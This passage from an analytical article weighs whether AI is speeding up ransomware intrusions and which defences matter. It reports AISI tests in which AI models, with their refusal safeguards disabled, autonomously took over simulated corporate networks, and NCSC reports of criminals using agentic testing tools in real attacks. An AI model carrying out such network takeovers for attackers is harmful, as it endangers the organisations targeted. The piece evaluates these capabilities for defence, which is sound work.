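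Neither company compared intrusions that used AI with intrusions that did not. CrowdStrike reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their activity by 89%, but a group that uses AI may attack many victims without it. The withdrawn paper by Siegel and colleagues reached its 80% by treating attacks by such groups as attacks that used AI. CrowdStrike did not do this, but its figure can't show that AI caused the fall in breakout time.

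Hutchins replies that breakout times were falling before generative AI was widely available. He points to CrowdStrike's own graph, which covers 2021 to 2025, and to the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The objection is good but rests on little data. Only the averages for 2021 and 2022 come from before criminals could have made much use of ChatGPT, so the graph shows just one annual fall from that period. The later falls could also have a different cause from the earlier one.

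Hutchins's stronger argument is that intruders never needed AI to be fast. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds, and WannaCry spread between networks without human direction. An ordinary script runs much faster than a language model can write a reply. Such a script could have produced CrowdStrike's fastest case, a breakout in 27 seconds. He thinks ransomware groups could have automated this stage years ago but had little reason to, because they were already succeeding.

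Stolen passwords are another possible explanation. Palo Alto Networks attributes 65% of initial break-ins to identity-based techniques, such as using stolen login details, and notes that intruders with valid accounts can move faster and attract less attention. An intruder who starts with an administrator's password may need to do almost nothing else to reach a second machine.

Faster malware development is an especially poor explanation for the faster intrusions. Both measurements start when the attacker breaks in, and criminals normally write their malware before then. AI can shorten the attack itself if it chooses the next step or, as JADEPUFFER's agent did, writes or repairs tools during the attack. If AI did speed up intrusions in 2025, that supports IBM's forecast about agents more than its claim about AI-generated malware.

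### The tests since Mythos Preview

Hutchins also argued that AI was not yet highly capable of breaking into networks, citing the AI Security Institute's (AISI) test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. According to AISI, the simulated network in the test, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Hutchins thought the model's 70% failure rate on a deliberately vulnerable network should have tempered the talk of AI-powered attackers.

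Newer models have overturned that result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder network with stronger security controls. Unlike The Last Ones, this network has no deliberately planted route to a takeover. Two OpenAI models found a route themselves in every run they completed.

| Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
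|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview come from an earlier AISI report, and the count of 12 comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. At that price, Hutchins's cost comparison, which started at about $8,000 per success, no longer favours hiring people.

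The test still differs from a real attack in important ways. AISI had disabled the safeguards that should make the public versions refuse such work. No security team was watching, and Thesis9 reports that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows that the model can find its way through a network when nobody interferes, but not how often a real security team would catch it.

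Criminals could be running models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines by the middle of 2027 if models that anyone can download stay about seven months behind the leading commercial ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a gap of that size on AISI's simulated networks. A long run cost about $46 with one downloadable model and $1.19 with another.

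So Hutchins's point about the weakness of the best models does not hold, but his doubts about speed are still partly justified. Even the fastest takeover of Zero Energy took more than five hours, and no published test seems to have measured whether AI reaches a second machine sooner than a skilled person would. The five hours and CrowdStrike's 29 minutes are not directly comparable, because a takeover is a much bigger task than a breakout.

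His claim that AI-driven attacks are extremely rare is also becoming outdated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several industries had reported attacks in which criminals used agent software designed for security testing. Attackers reportedly used one such program in an intrusion at the European Commission. The NCSC gave no count, so attacks could have risen from a very low level.

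The NCSC nevertheless agrees with Hutchins about what the attackers exploit. It found that none of the weaknesses were new, and said that the agents' tools gave typical attackers no capability they lacked before. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had said he expected more attacks because AI can find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because it has produced new methods (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

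### Whether defenders need AI as well

Vendors conclude from the speed figures that defenders must respond at "machine speed", by which they often mean with AI. Palo Alto Networks recommends AI agents that investigate alerts and isolate machines or cancel stolen passwords without waiting for a person. Richard Emerson of the company's Unit 42 thinks that organisations will have to fight AI with AI, but his colleague Andy Piazza puts more weight on prevention, because a team that depends on detecting and responding may struggle if attacks become faster or more numerous.

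Hutchins objects that faster analysis of alerts doesn't help if the rest of the response is slow. To contain an attack, an organisation must also decide what to do and cut off the intruder. If breakout takes 29 minutes and cutting off the intruder takes 30, the intruder reaches other machines first, even if an AI analyses the alert instantly. He recommends letting ordinary security software isolate a machine and lock the user's account whenever it detects something unmistakably malicious, such as an attempt to copy passwords from memory. Most such products can already do this.

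Both sides want software to contain obvious attacks without human approval, but they disagree about whether it needs a language model. Hutchins seems right that clear-cut alerts don't require one. An AI could be more useful for ambiguous alerts, which involve comparing records from several systems, but a mistake there is also more likely to shut down something the business needs.

Attackers may gain more from AI at first, partly because an attacker's agent can fail repeatedly with little consequence, whereas a defender's agent could disconnect a hospital's records system by mistake. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up.

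Responding minutes faster would not have changed the outcome of the Slopoly attack. The script was on the server for more than a week, so the defenders had time for a person to read the logs, hold a meeting and disconnect the machine. But they first had to notice the intruders.

### What would have mattered in this attack

IBM recommended that defenders block ClickFix, prefer behaviour-based detection, and search for traces of Hive0163. The table lists these and some other measures by attack stage, and shows what happens to each if a model has just written the malware.

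| What the attackers did | Measure | Effect of newly written malware |
|---|---|---|
| Tricked someone into pasting a command into the Windows Run box | Disable the Run box or monitor what people enter in it | None, because this happens before any backdoor arrives |
| Kept several backdoors on the network | Behaviour-based detection, with automatic isolation | Small, if the malware acts in ways the rules cover |
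| Contacted their own servers | Search for known files and addresses | Large, because new tools match nothing on the list |
| Probably looked for passwords and moved between machines | Protect stored passwords and restrict connections between machines | Small, because a new program meets the same barriers |
| Brought in AzCopy, probably to steal files | Block copying programs and cloud accounts that the organisation doesn't use | None, because AzCopy is legitimate software |
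| Encrypted files | Keep backups that intruders can't reach | None |

Blocking ClickFix would probably have helped most, because it could have stopped the attack before the group installed anything. Few office workers need the Run box. But this group has other ways in, and blocking ClickFix can't help against a flaw like the one in Cisco's firewall software.

Defenses inside the network help however intruders get in. Hutchins recommends Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps stored passwords isolated from the rest of the system, and a tool that gives every computer a different administrator password. Without such a tool, an intruder who steals one computer's administrator password can often use it on all the others. He also advises administrators never to log in to ordinary employees' computers with their most powerful accounts. IBM doesn't describe how the group moved through the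 network in this attack, but the group searched for privileged accounts in the case that Sophos investigated.

Servers also need limits on their outbound connections, a measure IBM doesn't mention. A server usually has to contact only a few outside addresses, so its owner can block all the others. A firewall set up this way would have blocked Slopoly's heartbeats, however original its code was. The list of allowed addresses takes work to maintain, and the block fails if the attackers use an allowed service.

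IBM's third recommendation fits poorly with its own forecast. Lists of known files and addresses help defenders find past break-ins, and they could use the list in the Slopoly report to find other victims of the same group. But if criminals start using each tool only once, such lists will be out of date by the time they are published. When IBM published the address of Slopoly's server, it marked the server as no longer active.

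Backups would have limited the damage from encryption, but they would not have removed the threat to publish stolen files. Palo Alto Networks found that about 41% of extortion victims in 2025 could restore their systems from backups, and that attackers had affected the backups in 26% of cases. Keeping fewer sensitive files on file servers and noticing large transfers out of the network would do more against the threat of publication.

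Defenders would take nearly all of these measures against human-written malware too. Piazza says that existing processes and controls can deal with AI-driven threats, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. But if criminals replace their tools more often, sharing signatures and addresses becomes less useful, while prevention and automatic containment become more useful.

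The Zero Energy result is a reason not to be complacent about the basics. Stronger controls alone did not keep the models out, although nobody was there to respond to alerts. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It is responding to agents that can take over networks, and a script that waits for a person's commands would not justify this reassessment.

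To test an organisation's defences, Hutchins recommends exercises in which a friendly team starts with access to an ordinary workstation and tries to reach a real attacker's goals. The Slopoly case suggests an easy additional test, in which the team puts a harmless, newly written script on a server, has it contact an outside machine every 30 seconds, and records how many days pass before anyone asks about it.
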